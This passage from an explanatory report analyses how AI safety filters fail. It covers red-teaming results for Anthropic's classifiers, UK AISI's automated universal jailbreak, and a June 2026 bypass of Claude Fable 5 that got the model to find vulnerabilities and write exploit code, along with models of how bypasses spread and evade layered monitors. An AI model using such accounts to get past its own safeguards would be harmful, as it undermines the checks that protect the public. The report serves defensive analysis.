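| Exchange classifier | 150 | 2 | 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Two-stage cascade, no probe | 27.8 | 5 | 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Probe and classifier | 3.5 | 1 | 198,000 | 0.050% |

The 40-fold reduction in compute is relative to the exchange classifier, which uses the most compute of the four. The final system uses about 1/29 as much compute as the old pair of classifiers. Anthropic's announcement, *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, puts the new system's added compute at roughly 1% for Claude Opus 4, compared with 23.7% for the first system.

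The announcement also says that refusals fell by 87%, from 0.38% to 0.05%. But by the time of this comparison, a version of the old design refused only 0.073%, and both intermediate designs refused less than the final one. Most of the drop in refusals therefore came before the probe, which mainly reduced the compute the system needed.

The evidence that the final system is harder to break is weaker than it looks in the table. Its rate of high-risk vulnerabilities was 0.005 per thousand attempts, compared with 0.019 for the old design, but these rates are based on 1 and 13 discoveries respectively. If the two systems were equally easy to break and every attempt were independent, a result at least this favourable to the new one would still occur about 15% of the time. The same calculation gives about 25% for the exchange classifier, which had 2 discoveries.

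The tests also differed. The four systems protected different Claude models. For the last two, Anthropic also raised the top reward, replaced half of the questions and gave testers sample questions with the grading criteria. These changes should have helped the attackers, so the newer systems may be better than their rates imply. The newer design is also plausibly stronger because it fixes two known weaknesses.

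### What 1,700 hours without a universal jailbreak can show

Testers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the final system. The one high-risk vulnerability took 30 hours to find, and nobody found a universal jailbreak. This result puts only a loose limit on how easily these testers could find one.

If universal jailbreaks turn up at a constant rate of λ per hour of searching, the chance of finding none in T hours is e^(−λT). This chance is 5% when λT is about 3, so a search that finds none in T hours rules out only rates above about 3/T at the usual 95% confidence level. For T = 1,736, that limit is about one universal jailbreak per 580 hours.

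If users of a popular service together spent 1,000 hours a day on jailbreaks and found one every 580 hours of effort, the first would appear after about 14 hours on average. The test result is also consistent with users never finding one, so an operator can't use it to predict whether the system will last for a day or for years.

The public demonstration shows how stopping a test early can mislead. If participants spread their 3,700 hours evenly over the week, they had spent about 2,600 by the end of the fifth day, more than the entire test of the second system took. Anthropic could have stopped then and truthfully announced that nobody had passed, but four people passed in the next two days.

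A constant rate is also unrealistic, because hours worked by different people can't simply be added together. The only universal attack found on the exchange classifier took 100 hours, according to the person who found it. If such an attack always takes one person 100 hours of learning, 170 people who each try for ten hours will never find it. Active participants averaged about 26 hours each in the first bounty test and 11 in the demonstration, so a few very persistent attackers could be more dangerous than you would expect from the total hours.

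Different attackers can also get different results on the same system. In the bounty test of the two-stage cascade without a probe, no attack got the system to answer all the questions in as much detail as an unguarded model would. Cunningham and colleagues report in a footnote that experts outside the programme found universal jailbreaks for this system, but needed substantial effort and automated tools.

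Whether a classifier has failed also depends on what counts as a successful attack. In June 2026, after a bypass of a deployed Claude model had prompted the US government to intervene, Anthropic described the bypass as narrow. It still maintained that nobody had found a universal jailbreak for Claude Mythos, as the programmer Willison (2026) noted on his blog. Both claims may be correct, but a system that resists every universal jailbreak can still give a dangerous answer to someone who needs only that answer.

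Testing hours are more useful for comparing systems than for predicting when one will fail. If similar people attack two systems under the same rules, the one that takes them longer to break is probably more robust. The four attacks that worked on all the questions against the old design took 27 hours on average, and the only such attack on the exchange classifier took 100, so even this comparison rests on very few cases.

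### Tests by outsiders

All these results come from Anthropic, and everyone who wrote the second paper works there. The most detailed outside tests come from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that attacks the safeguards of leading AI companies. However, in the talk *State of Jailbreaks*, an AISI member describes working with Anthropic on the classifiers, which included finding attacks, reporting them and helping to fix them.

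UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025) says the institute's testers found universal jailbreaks for every system they examined, but that the work had become much harder. An expert needed 10 minutes to find and apply a published method to one model, while developing a new method for another, released six months later, took more than 7 hours. The report names Constitutional Classifiers among the safeguards behind such progress, but does not identify the two models.

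In June, Franco (2026) published a broader automated test of Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Fable 5, using 7,826 harmful requests in ten categories. The attacks produced 1,620 confirmed harmful answers from Opus 4.8 and 702 from Fable 5. The test doesn't measure how well the classifiers did their particular job, because it covered the models' own safety training as well as any filters around them, and many kinds of harm besides weapons.

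UK AISI's *Boundary Point Jailbreaking*, published in February 2026, describes a much more direct test, in which an automated attack produced a universal jailbreak against Constitutional Classifiers. Anthropic confirmed that the jailbreak would have met its bounty programme's standard for a universal jailbreak. AISI doesn't say which generation of the classifiers it attacked.

AISI graded the answers by how many specific technical details they contained. The attack raised the average score on a set of harmful biology questions from 0% to 25.5%, and simple changes to how the questions were asked raised it to 68%. The attack cost about $330 and took about 660,000 queries, more than three times as many as human testers had sent to Anthropic's second system. Hours of human effort are therefore a poor measure of how many queries an automated attack can send.

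AISI could see only whether the classifier blocked each attempt. With so little feedback, the search by Nasr and colleagues would have done little better than guessing. Even so, few criminals could have carried out AISI's attack at the time. AISI spent months developing it, and a researcher at a leading company needed several weeks to reproduce it even with AISI's help. AISI also used accounts that were exempt from bans. According to *Boundary Point Jailbreaking of Black-Box LLMs*, the paper on the attack, the attack triggers a relatively large number of flags before it succeeds. A company that counted flags across many requests could notice the attack in progress, even if its classifier would pass the finished jailbreak.

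## The Claude Fable 5 bypass and suspension of June 2026

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public on 9 June 2026. Three days later, the US government restricted access to it because of a reported bypass, and Anthropic switched the model off for everyone.

Fable 5 uses the same underlying model as Claude Mythos 5, which Anthropic offers only to selected organisations because it is so good at finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities. The main difference is that Fable has stricter filters, which cover cybersecurity and most of biology and chemistry. SC Media reports that these filters use a probe followed by a classifier, as Anthropic's final Constitutional Classifiers do. When the filters block a request, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers it and the user sees a notice.

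### From launch to suspension

Anthropic says its own staff, the US government, UK AISI and private organisations tested Fable's safeguards for thousands of hours before launch. Anthropic reported in its launch announcement that a bounty programme had found no universal jailbreak in more than 1,000 hours, although UK AISI had made progress towards one in a brief test. Finding none in 1,000 hours rules out only discovery rates above about one per 330 hours, by the 3/T rule from the previous section. CyberScoop pointed out that Anthropic didn't say whether testers had found partial jailbreaks.

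Early outside tests were encouraging. In a static test, one of Anthropic's partners sent Fable single harmful requests, some combined with 30 published jailbreak techniques, and Fable complied with none. The security researcher Jamieson O'Reilly tried longer exploitation tasks and told Information Age that Fable handed every turn to Opus 4.8 (*Anthropic releases ‘Mythos-level’ chatbot to public*).

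Researchers at Amazon then found a way past the filters. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), their prompting method got Fable to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the vulnerability.

At 5:21 pm Eastern time on 12 June, Anthropic received an export-control directive barring foreign nationals, including the company's own foreign employees, from using either model. The law firm Greenberg Traurig says a US official confirmed that the directive came from the Commerce Department. Anthropic couldn't reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone. Willison, who was sending Fable a test message every minute, got his first error at 9:59 pm.

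On 26 June, the government allowed a set of US organisations to use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable returned worldwide on 1 July with a new classifier.

### The dispute over how serious it was

David Sacks, co-chair of the president's council of science advisers, has given the fullest public account of the government's position. According to Tom's Hardware in *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* (2026), Sacks said that the administration had asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the bypass or withdraw the model, and that Amodei refused. Sacks argued that a bypass that lets people use a cyberweapon is serious, and added that Anthropic itself had lobbied for Mythos to be regulated as a cyberweapon.

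Anthropic mentions no such request in its public accounts. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says that the directive gave no details of the security concern and that the government had offered only verbal evidence of a narrow bypass. The company argues that every safeguard in the industry has gaps of this kind, so recalling models because of them would stop nearly all new releases.

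Anthropic mainly argued that the bypass gave attackers nothing new. It found that Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 could identify the same vulnerabilities. All eight models it tested, including the much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same exploit demonstration.

This is good evidence that the answers in Amazon's report did little harm, but weaker evidence about what the bypass could unlock. If the researchers tried their method only on easy vulnerabilities, less capable models would match the results even if the method could unlock more. A better test would use the method on vulnerabilities that only a Mythos-class model can find, and check whether the filter still passes the request. Anthropic says the method exposed no capabilities unique to Mythos, but it doesn't describe such a test.

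The exploit demonstration also casts some doubt on Anthropic's description of the bypass as minor. The 12 June statement mentions only finding vulnerabilities, and the demonstration first appears in the 30 June post. Anthropic's later list of what Fable's filters should block includes exploit development. A simple demonstration may not count as exploit development, but it is closer than finding a known flaw to the behaviour Anthropic most wanted to prevent.

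### A wide safety margin

Anthropic sorts cybersecurity requests into four categories. Fable's filters are meant to block prohibited uses, such as writing ransomware, and high-risk uses that also have legitimate purposes, such as testing a company's defences by breaking in. They also block many low-risk requests, such as finding vulnerabilities that other tools can already find, and some benign ones, such as debugging. Anthropic calls this deliberate overblocking a safety margin and says Fable's was much larger than any earlier model's.

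A wide margin means a low threshold. The rule given earlier puts the best threshold at F / (F + M), where F is the harm from a false positive and M the harm from a miss. M is high for a model that can help with serious cyberattacks. Sending blocked requests to Opus 4.8 reduces F, because the user still gets an answer. If a miss does 999 times as much harm as a false positive, the best threshold is 0.1%. If the fallback halves F, the best threshold falls to about 0.05%.

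The margin can also limit what a bypass unlocks. Suppose a filter scores requests from 0 to 100, and a bypass lowers every score by 40 points:

| Request | Normal score | Score with the bypass | Result at a threshold of 60 | Result at a threshold of 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Build a complete attack | 90 | 50 | passes | blocked |
| Find a simple vulnerability | 45 | 5 | passes | passes |

With the lower threshold, the bypass gets the attacker only the simple vulnerability, which a filter with a threshold of 60 would have allowed even without the bypass. Anthropic calls this a minor jailbreak, and it classifies all the Fable jailbreaks reported by 30 June this way. The numbers here are invented, and a real bypass might not lower every score equally. A bypass that made the attack request look completely harmless would get past both thresholds.

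The safety margin in Fable's filters means they also catch ordinary users' harmless requests. Anthropic said at launch that the filters triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions, whereas its weapons classifiers would have refused 0.05% of traffic in their trial. The two figures aren't directly comparable, since a session can contain many requests, but Fable's filters clearly interfered with far more legitimate work. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Fable 5 is back worldwide after a two-week government ban* notes that users were already complaining before the suspension.

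### One gap or a collapse

The public evidence points to one discovered gap in the filter rather than a collapse. Neither Anthropic nor Sacks mentions a change to the filter between 9 and 12 June, so the weakness was probably there at launch, as PIGuard's was before anyone ran an adaptive attack on it. A bypass lowers the detection rate only to the extent that people use it, and neither Anthropic nor Sacks says that anyone outside the testing was using this one. The service did end abruptly, but because of a legal order.

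There is no evidence that the method worked on a wide range of dangerous requests or spread among attackers, so calling the bypass a collapse isn't justified. The lack of evidence is only mildly reassuring, because successful attackers have good reason to keep quiet.

### What the 99% figure measures

Anthropic trained the new classifier specifically to recognise the behaviour in Amazon's report. The company says the classifier blocks the reported technique in more than 99% of cases, and that in a very small share of cases the model may give information too vague to help an attacker. The classifier also produces more false positives in routine coding and debugging. Anthropic didn't publish the size of that increase, which operators would need as much as the 99% figure to evaluate the fix.

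The figure is a detection rate for one known technique, so it doesn't cover variants or new techniques. Suppose the classifier blocks 99% of attempts using the original technique but only half of those using a variant. If 10% of attempts use the variant, the overall detection rate is 0.9 × 99% + 0.1 × 50%, or about 94%. If every attacker switches to the variant, the overall rate falls to 50%, even though the classifier would still block 99% of attempts using the original. The detector LADE lost half its detection rate in this way after the attacker adapted to its update.

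Anthropic also says that researchers at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested both the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. CAISI is part of the Commerce Department, which had issued the directive. If Anthropic's account is accurate, the department's own experts thought highly even of the version that Amazon's researchers had bypassed. The department and its experts could both be right, since a filter can be strong overall and still have a gap.

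### A scale for jailbreak severity

The government and Anthropic had no agreed way to judge how severe a bypass was, so Anthropic began drafting a severity scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* (2026) compares the scale with the Common Vulnerability Scoring System, which security teams use to rate software flaws.

The draft that Anthropic published after Fable's return has five levels, from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical), where CJS stands for Cyber Jailbreak Severity. Each level is meant to be several times as serious as the one below. The level depends on the sum of four scores:

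- **Capability gain:** how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond tools that are already available.
- **Breadth:** how many different targets or kinds of attack it works on.
- **Ease of weaponization:** how little effort and skill it takes to turn the technique into a working attack.
- **Discoverability:** how easily an attacker could obtain the technique. A public technique gets the full score, and one that a trusted reporter keeps confidential gets zero.

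Assessors can raise the resulting level but not lower it. They might raise it if a narrow jailbreak revealed a critical vulnerability in widely used software, or if the developer had no quick way to fix the problem.

A jailbreak with a capability gain of zero is rated CJS-0, however broad or easy it is. Anthropic's example is Log4Shell, a serious software vulnerability that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that got a model to find Log4Shell then would have been rated severe, but today it would be CJS-0 because every vulnerability scanner now detects the flaw. If Anthropic is right that weaker models could do everything in Amazon's report, the bypass that led to the worldwide suspension would presumably also be CJS-0.

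Rating severity against available tools makes sense for deciding how urgently to respond, but it is a poor measure of the filter. The same gap could be rated less severe just because a competitor releases a stronger model. The rating also depends on what the finder happened to try. A powerful bypass demonstrated on an easy vulnerability could get a low score unless the assessors investigate further or use their discretion to raise it.

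### Outside reports as an alarm

Amazon's researchers provided a reliable label for a miss, which AI filters usually lack. Finding and reporting misses is part of a security researcher's job.

Since June, Anthropic has expanded this channel with a HackerOne programme for reporting suspected cyber jailbreaks of Fable. It also said it was creating a team to monitor the main submission channels around the clock. For the most severe class of jailbreak, such as one attackers are using to cause devastating damage to power grids or banks, it promises to start deploying preliminary mitigations as soon as it confirms the severity.

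Round-the-clock monitoring speeds up the response to a report, but it doesn't make anyone find a bypass or decide to report it sooner. If five people independently find the same bypass and each has a 20% chance of reporting it, the chance that nobody does is 0.8⁵, or about 33%. A month without reports could therefore mean that the filter is working, that few people are testing it, or that those who got past it are keeping the method to themselves.

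The operator also can't learn from a report how often others have used the bypass. Anthropic stores Fable traffic for 30 days by default, partly to investigate jailbreaks, so it could search recent conversations for earlier uses. But it would have to recognise the technique there, and conversations older than 30 days would usually have been deleted.

It also matters who receives a report of a bypass, because an operator can't start a repair until it knows which technique to block. Tom's Hardware cites a Semafor source close to the White House as saying that Amazon took the June finding to the government. On 12 June, Anthropic could say only that it had reviewed a report it believed was the basis of the directive.

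### False positives and further bypasses since July

Anthropic has since made Fable's filters much less restrictive:

| Date in 2026 | Change | Effect reported by Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| 1 July | New classifier for the reported bypass | More false positives in coding, number not given |
| 7 August | New biology rules and retraining | About 85% fewer biology fallbacks |
| September | Fable 5.1 | About 60% fewer cyber interventions per Claude Code session than with Fable 5's previous safeguards |
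| November | Fable 5.2 | About 60% fewer cyber blocks and 40% fewer biology blocks than with Fable 5.1 |

For the biology update, Anthropic retrained the classifier instead of only moving its threshold. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains that the company first rewrote the rules to describe harmless uses in more detail, then built new training data for the retraining. When a classifier separates harmless from harmful requests more accurately, an operator can narrow the margin without necessarily missing more harmful requests. Anthropic says it checked that the new version still generally triggered on harmful and dual-use research.

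The September reduction is partly due to a change in policy. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* says users may now ask the model to find software vulnerabilities, though not to develop exploits for them. Blocking such a request, which was correct under the old rules, now counts as a false positive. In June, Amazon's researchers had needed a bypass mostly to find vulnerabilities.

Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) gives Anthropic's figure of 55% fewer blocks overall for Fable 5.2. The two 60% reductions in cyber blocks don't measure quite the same thing, because the first covers Claude Code sessions and the second covers three products. If they did, the November level would be 16% of the level before September. It is unclear how the November level compares with that of the original June release, since Anthropic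 didn't say how much the July classifier had increased false positives.

Fewer blocks can also mean more misses, as in the earlier example of a failing filter whose results look like those of a day with few attacks. Anthropic says the 5.2 safeguards are as robust as those of 5.1. For 5.1, it commissioned tests from two outside organisations and automated attacks from the security company Gray Swan. It reported no evidence of a critical-severity jailbreak in Fable 5, Opus 5 or Fable 5.1.

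If "critical" means what it does in the draft scale, that assurance covers only the highest of the five levels, so testers could have found a high-severity jailbreak without contradicting it. Anthropic's published accounts up to November describe no further bypass on the scale of the June episode, but they don't give the number or severity of the reports the HackerOne programme received.

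## Why some filters fail gradually and others at once

The filters in these five cases mostly stayed the same while the attacks on them changed. The table compares how fast the attacks changed and how people found out.

| Case | What changed | How fast | Who noticed, and how |
|---|---|---|---|
| Email spam, 2003–2008 | Spammers' wording and technical tricks | Mostly over months or years | Recipients, who saw spam in their inboxes |
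| Card fraud | Fraudsters' methods and honest customers' habits | Mostly over months, but card testing can do serious damage within hours | Cardholders, who disputed payments days or weeks later |
| Twelve AI defences | The attack used in the test | Between one test and the next | Researchers, whose adapted attacks succeeded |
| Constitutional Classifiers | Attackers' knowledge of the filters | First complete passes on the sixth day of the public test | Anthropic, through an automated grader |
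| Claude Fable 5 | Researchers discovered a bypass | Three days from release to shutdown | Amazon's researchers, who got answers the filters should have blocked |

In every case, people found the problem by examining what the filter had let through, not from the filter's own operating figures. The delay before discovery ranged from less than a day for spam to weeks for card fraud. According to the Miami Herald (2026), Amazon sent its report to the Commerce Department on 12 June, the day Anthropic switched Fable off, so the response took only hours once officials had it.

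Some of the fast changes in the table aren't falls in a detection rate. For the twelve defences, only the estimate of their strength collapsed, and Fable's service stopped because of a legal order. The steepest measured falls, such as the spam filter's drop from 80% to zero, happened in laboratories. The public record of these cases has no measurement of a deployed filter's detection rate collapsing within a day, so explanations of how that could happen rely mainly on simple models and experiments.

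### A bypass that many attackers share

Suppose a share a of all attacks uses the same bypass. The filter detects a share d₀ of the ordinary attacks and d₁ of those that use the bypass, so its overall detection rate is

(1 − a) × d₀ + a × d₁

If d₀ is 95% and d₁ is 5%, the rate falls by 0.9 percentage points for each percentage point added to the share of attacks that use the bypass. The table compares a bypass whose share doubles every day with one whose share grows by one percentage point a day.

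| Day | Share, doubling daily | Detection rate | Share, rising 1 point a day | Detection rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 94% | 1% | 94% |
| 1 | 2% | 93% | 2% | 93% |
| 3 | 8% | 88% | 4% | 91% |
| 6 | 64% | 37% | 7% | 89% |
| 29 | – | – | 30% | 68% |

The bypass is equally effective in both columns, and the two detection rates are identical for the first two days. By day 6, one filter has almost stopped working, while the other's detection rate has dropped five points. Even an operator with perfect labels on day 1 couldn't tell which of the two cases they were in.

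The share can't keep doubling after day 6, because it would reach 128% on day 7. It is more realistic to assume that the ratio of attacks with the bypass to attacks without it doubles at regular intervals. For the share to rise from 10% to 90%, this ratio has to grow 81-fold, from 1/9 to 9, which takes about 6.3 doublings. If the ratio doubles every day, most of the collapse happens within a week. If it doubles every month, the same collapse takes about half a year. A team that reviews the filter weekly would see the first failure as sudden and the second as gradual, even though the filter has the same weakness in both cases.

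The doubling time depends on how easily attackers can copy the method and how willing they are to share it. Copying can be very easy. When Jain and colleagues replayed successful attacks unchanged on the same model, two thirds worked again. Sharing is less certain, because selling or publishing a bypass makes the operator more likely to hear about it. Habit can also slow the spread, as it seems to have done among spammers who kept using old software. None of the studies of these five cases tracked the share from day to day, so the doubling times here are only illustrations.

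Detection can drop suddenly even if a bypass doesn't spread, when one attacker sends much of the harmful traffic. If a single group sends 60% of the attacks and switches to the bypass overnight, the detection rate falls from 95% to 41%. This could realistically happen in card testing, where one attack can involve more than a million attempts. It may also matter for AI models when dangerous requests are rare, because one persistent user could then send a large share of them.

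### Many attackers within reach of the threshold

Attackers can also get past a filter at the same time without communicating, if the same change makes doing so worthwhile for all of them. *Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) models this as a game in which an operator publishes a classifier, and then the people it will classify can alter their inputs, which takes money or effort. In the paper's opening example, a school uses the number of books in a family's home to predict how well a child will do. Parents who know this can buy books that nobody reads.

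In the model, a rejection counts as −1 and an acceptance as +1, so a rejected person gains 2 by getting accepted. Like the spammers in the game by Dalvi and colleagues, people make the lowest-cost change that gets them accepted, provided that it costs less than 2. The size of the failure therefore depends on how many rejected people are close enough to the threshold to do this.

An invented example shows how this can make a failure abrupt. A filter blocks items that score 60 or more and catches 950 of 1,000 harmful items. Getting an item through is worth $20 to the attacker. In one population, the 950 blocked items have scores spread evenly from 60 to 100. In the other, they all score between 78 and 82, perhaps because their senders use the same software.

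| Cost of lowering the score by one point | Points an attacker can afford | Detection rate, scores spread out | Detection rate, scores clustered |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1.15 | 17.4 | 54% | 95% |
| $1.00 | 20.0 | 47.5% | 47.5% |
| $0.90 | 22.2 | 42% | 0% |

When evasion takes attackers about a fifth less effort, the filter's detection rate drops by 12 points for the spread-out population and to zero for the clustered one. Before that, the clustered population looks much less dangerous, because all its items are too far above the threshold for any attacker to try to evade the filter.

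A cheaper rewriting tool could cause such a fall in cost. The operator could also cause the failure by raising the threshold to reduce false positives. If rewriting costs $1.15 a point, raising the threshold from 60 to 64 would let attackers afford to get about 85% of the clustered items past the filter, and the detection rate would fall from 95% to about 14%. An operator who tested the new threshold only on old items, from before attackers responded, would see no drop in detection, because the clustered items among them all score at least 78.

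Hardt and colleagues recommend designing the classifier for the altered inputs it will receive. If attackers can lower a score by up to 20 points, an operator who wants to stop items that originally scored 60 or more can set the threshold at 40. This also blocks harmless items that score between 40 and 60, unless their senders alter them too. The researchers report that their method beat a standard classifier on review spam from Apontador, a Brazilian social network, even when spammers gamed the classifier only a little and the estimates of how hard reviews are to alter were somewhat wrong. They consider secrecy a weak alternative, because details leak and outsiders can learn about a classifier from its decisions.

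"Strategic Classification" proves that an efficient algorithm can get close to the best possible result if attackers' costs are separable, which roughly means that each input has a price that doesn't depend on the starting point. Going from 50 books to 100, for example, costs the price of the extra books. For costs in general, the paper proves that finding a nearly optimal classifier is NP-hard, so probably no efficient method always works.

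The assumption that both sides know the costs is a bigger problem for security filters, because a newly discovered bypass is an easy way past the filter that the operator's estimate didn't include. The model also assumes that everyone responds immediately, whereas real attackers need time to learn that a change has become worthwhile. It is therefore a better guide to how far a detection rate could fall than to how quickly.

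### Layers that miss the same items

Using several filters in sequence should make a complete failure less likely. If two filters each miss 5% of harmful items and their misses are independent, both miss only 0.25%. With correlated misses, the share that gets past both is

m₁ × m₂ + ρ × √(m₁(1 − m₁) × m₂(1 − m₂))

Here m₁ and m₂ are the two miss rates and ρ is the correlation between the misses. For two filters that each miss 5%, a correlation of 0.3 raises the combined miss rate from 0.25% to about 1.7%. With a correlation of 1, the combined rate is 5%, so the second filter adds nothing.

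A shared blind spot can make two filters' misses very highly correlated. Suppose 4% of harmful items use a disguise that neither filter recognises, and each filter independently misses 1% of the rest. Each filter then misses about 5% of all harmful items, as before, but about 4% get past both, which is 16 times what an operator would calculate by multiplying the two miss rates. The second filter is there to catch what the first misses, and although it misses only about 5% of all harmful items, it misses about 80% of those. A third filter with the same blind spot would hardly help.

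The combined miss rate also stays at 4% only while attackers don't know about the disguise. Once they do, the disguise's share of attacks can rise towards 100%, and every layer fails at the same time. If the layers had different weaknesses, attackers would need to find at least two bypasses. After they got past one filter, the other would still block their items, and the operator might notice it suddenly catching items that the first used to block.

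Filters trained on the same published attacks probably have similar blind spots, which may be one reason combining several filters didn't stop the attacks by Nasr and colleagues. In Anthropic's two-stage cascade, the second classifier depends more directly on the first stage, a probe, because it never checks an exchange that the probe passes. Mail services are better protected when they check both the wording of a message and the server that sent it.

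### A change in the filter's inputs

A filter can also fail without any attacker if its inputs change. Many safety classifiers take embeddings as input, which are lists of numbers that a language model computes to represent a text. When a company updates the language model, the same text may get a different embedding, and a classifier trained on the old embeddings may start to misclassify the text.

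Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *I Can't Believe It's Not Robust*, simulated such changes. They took 10,000 comments from news sites, half of them toxic, and computed embeddings with two of Alibaba's Qwen models. They trained a simple linear classifier on 70% of the comments and kept 20% for testing. Then they altered the test embeddings by increasing amounts without retraining the classifier.

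The classifier's ROC-AUC started between 0.85 and 0.90. It fell by less than 5% for alterations of up to 0.01 on the researchers' scale, but above 0.02 it was close to 0.5, the level of random guessing (0.4975 at 0.028). The classifier's average confidence fell much less, from 0.85 to 0.73, and its confidence was above 0.8 for 72% of the comments it misclassified. Sahoo and colleagues call these errors silent failures, because an operator who looked only at confidence could think the classifier was still working.

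At least one of the three kinds of change in the study was much larger than the abstract suggests. According to the abstract, an alteration of 0.02 turns an embedding by about 1°. That is right for the kind in which the researchers moved every embedding by 0.02 in the same direction. In another kind, they added independent random noise with a standard deviation of 0.02 to each of the embedding's 896 numbers. The total length of that noise is about 0.02 × √896, or 0.6, compared with a length of 1 for the embedding itself. In so many dimensions, random noise is nearly always almost perpendicular to the embedding, so it turns the embedding by about 31°. A classifier's failure after a change of that size is much less surprising.

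Sahoo and colleagues report that ROC-AUC fell to roughly chance level for all three kinds of change at the largest sizes they tested. Two of the results are hard to explain. Moving every embedding by the same amount in the same direction adds nearly the same constant to every score of a linear classifier, so it should hardly change the ranking of the comments or ROC-AUC, which depends only on the ranking.

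The sharpness of the drop is also puzzling. The researchers attribute it to noise overwhelming the signal, but by their own estimate a typical score at an alteration of 0.02 is about 1 and the noise has a standard deviation of about 0.6. Noise of that size would change the classification of only about 5% of such comments. Random noise should also degrade the ranking gradually as it grows. Other researchers would need to reproduce the sudden drop between 0.01 and 0.02 before an operator could treat it as a general property of such classifiers.

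Sahoo and colleagues also found that toxic and harmless comments were about 20% harder to separate with an instruction-tuned model (one trained to follow users' requests) than with a base model. But the instruction-tuned model had 4 billion parameters and the base model had 0.6 billion, so the difference could have come from their size or design.

The experiment involved no attacker and no real model update. Sahoo and colleagues acknowledge that real updates may change embeddings differently, and say they don't know how large such changes typically are. The basic risk is still plausible, and it would also apply to linear probes, such as the one in Anthropic's second system, if an operator kept using an old probe with a new model. The failure would be abrupt, though on a date the operator knows in advance, because the new model takes effect all at once, much as poisoned spam takes effect when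 the operator retrains the filter.

### Early-warning signals from tipping-point theory

Ecologists have studied whether sudden collapses give any warning. A shallow lake can stay clear for years while fertiliser and other nutrients accumulate, and then quickly turn murky. Water plants help keep the lake clear, and clear water lets the plants grow, but this feedback fails once there are too many nutrients. *Expecting the Unexpected* (Dakos, 2011), a doctoral thesis that includes a 2009 review by Marten Scheffer and others, explains how observers could tell that such a lake is close to a tipping point.

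The main signal is critical slowing down, which means that the system takes longer and longer to recover from small disturbances. Dakos illustrates it with a simple equation for the state x of a system:

dx/dt = γ(x − a)(x − b)

If a is smaller than b, the system is stable at a, and b marks the edge beyond which it doesn't return. A small disturbance ε from the stable state shrinks according to

dε/dt = −γ(b − a) × ε

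The recovery rate is therefore proportional to the distance between the stable state and the edge. If γ is 1 and the distance is 2, half of a disturbance disappears in about 0.35 units of time. If the distance is 0.1, the same recovery takes about 6.9 units, 20 times as long.

Weather and other random influences constantly disturb the lake, so researchers can measure its recovery without disturbing it themselves. When recovery is slow, each measurement of the lake resembles the previous one more closely. In the example, the correlation between measurements one unit of time apart rises from about 0.14 to 0.90. The measurements also vary more, because new disturbances arrive before the old ones have faded. Dakos reports that the correlation increased before each of eight abrupt climate changes in the Earth's past.

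The theory could apply to a filter only if something raised its detection rate again after a drop. Nothing does this for a fixed filter, but regular retraining can. If a new trick used to lower the detection rate for three days, and the latest ones have lowered it for six and then twelve, the operator is probably falling behind the attackers and should worry even before a larger failure.

A feedback loop could in theory also create a real tipping point in card fraud filters, because undisputed frauds count as genuine payments in the training data. When a filter misses more fraud, its training data gets worse, which can cause it to miss even more. The card fraud studies described earlier don't report such a collapse.

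A newly discovered bypass is a different kind of event. The review *Early Warning Signals in Ecological Time-Series* (Alvarez-Martinez and Miramontes, 2026) distinguishes four ways an ecosystem can tip. The review covers only ecosystems, so the table's filter examples are analogies.

| Cause of tipping | What happens | Closest equivalent for a filter | Slowing down beforehand? |
|---|---|---|---|
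| Bifurcation | A slow change gradually removes the system's stability | Retraining falls further and further behind new tricks | Yes |
| Noise | Random fluctuations push the system over the edge | Several new tricks happen to arrive together | No |
| Rate | Conditions change faster than the system can follow | A bypass spreads faster than the operator can retrain | No |
| Shock | One large disturbance moves the system directly into another state | Someone discovers a complete bypass | No |

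Until someone discovers a bypass, no item that uses it reaches the filter, so even an ideal statistical method couldn't extract a warning from the filter's earlier detection rates or their fluctuations. Dakos writes that early-warning signals in ecosystems similarly can't reveal a shift caused by a fast, permanent change in outside conditions. Boettiger, Ross and Hastings (2013), in *Early warning signals*, include large outside forces among the causes of sudden shifts that happen without slowing down. They also describe systems that slow down without a sudden shift, so the signal can be a false alarm.

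The signals haven't been very reliable in real ecosystems either. O'Brien, Deb and colleagues (2023), in *Early warning signals have limited applicability to empirical lake data*, examined plankton records from nine lakes. They classified 18 records, two per lake, and only four appeared to contain the kind of transition for which the theory predicts slowing down. Most indicators did no better than chance. Methods that combined several measurements did slightly better than those that used one, and a recent machine-learning model did poorly. Lakes are among the best-studied examples of tipping points, so there is little reason to expect the same indicators to work better on fraud or jailbreak data.

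Some of the earlier successes may also reflect how researchers chose their examples. Boettiger and Hastings (2012), in *Early Warning Signals and the Prosecutor's Fallacy*, simulated systems that collapsed purely by chance and found that common warning signals often appeared in them anyway. This is probably because such a system has just had an unusual run of pushes in one direction, which can look like slow recovery. A researcher who studies only systems known to have collapsed will therefore find too many false signals. The five filter cases are a selected sample too, because we know of them only through failures someone noticed or attacks someone published. They can't show how often filters collapse, or how often the same warning signs appear in filters that keep working.

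The operator may still get some warning before an attacker finds a bypass, but from the attacker's behaviour rather than the filter's accuracy. For example, UK AISI's automated jailbreak set off many flags before it succeeded. The operator gets no such warning if the attacker develops the bypass on a copy of the filter or on a similar service, or gets lucky early on.

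## Detecting failure from scores when no labels arrive

An operator without labels still has the score the filter gave each item, and can compare recent scores with those from a period when the filter worked well. If the scores no longer look similar, something has changed, though not necessarily the filter's accuracy. Leong (2026), in *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers*, tested monitors that make this comparison on four classifiers that detect harmful requests to AI models.

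### Comparing new scores with old ones

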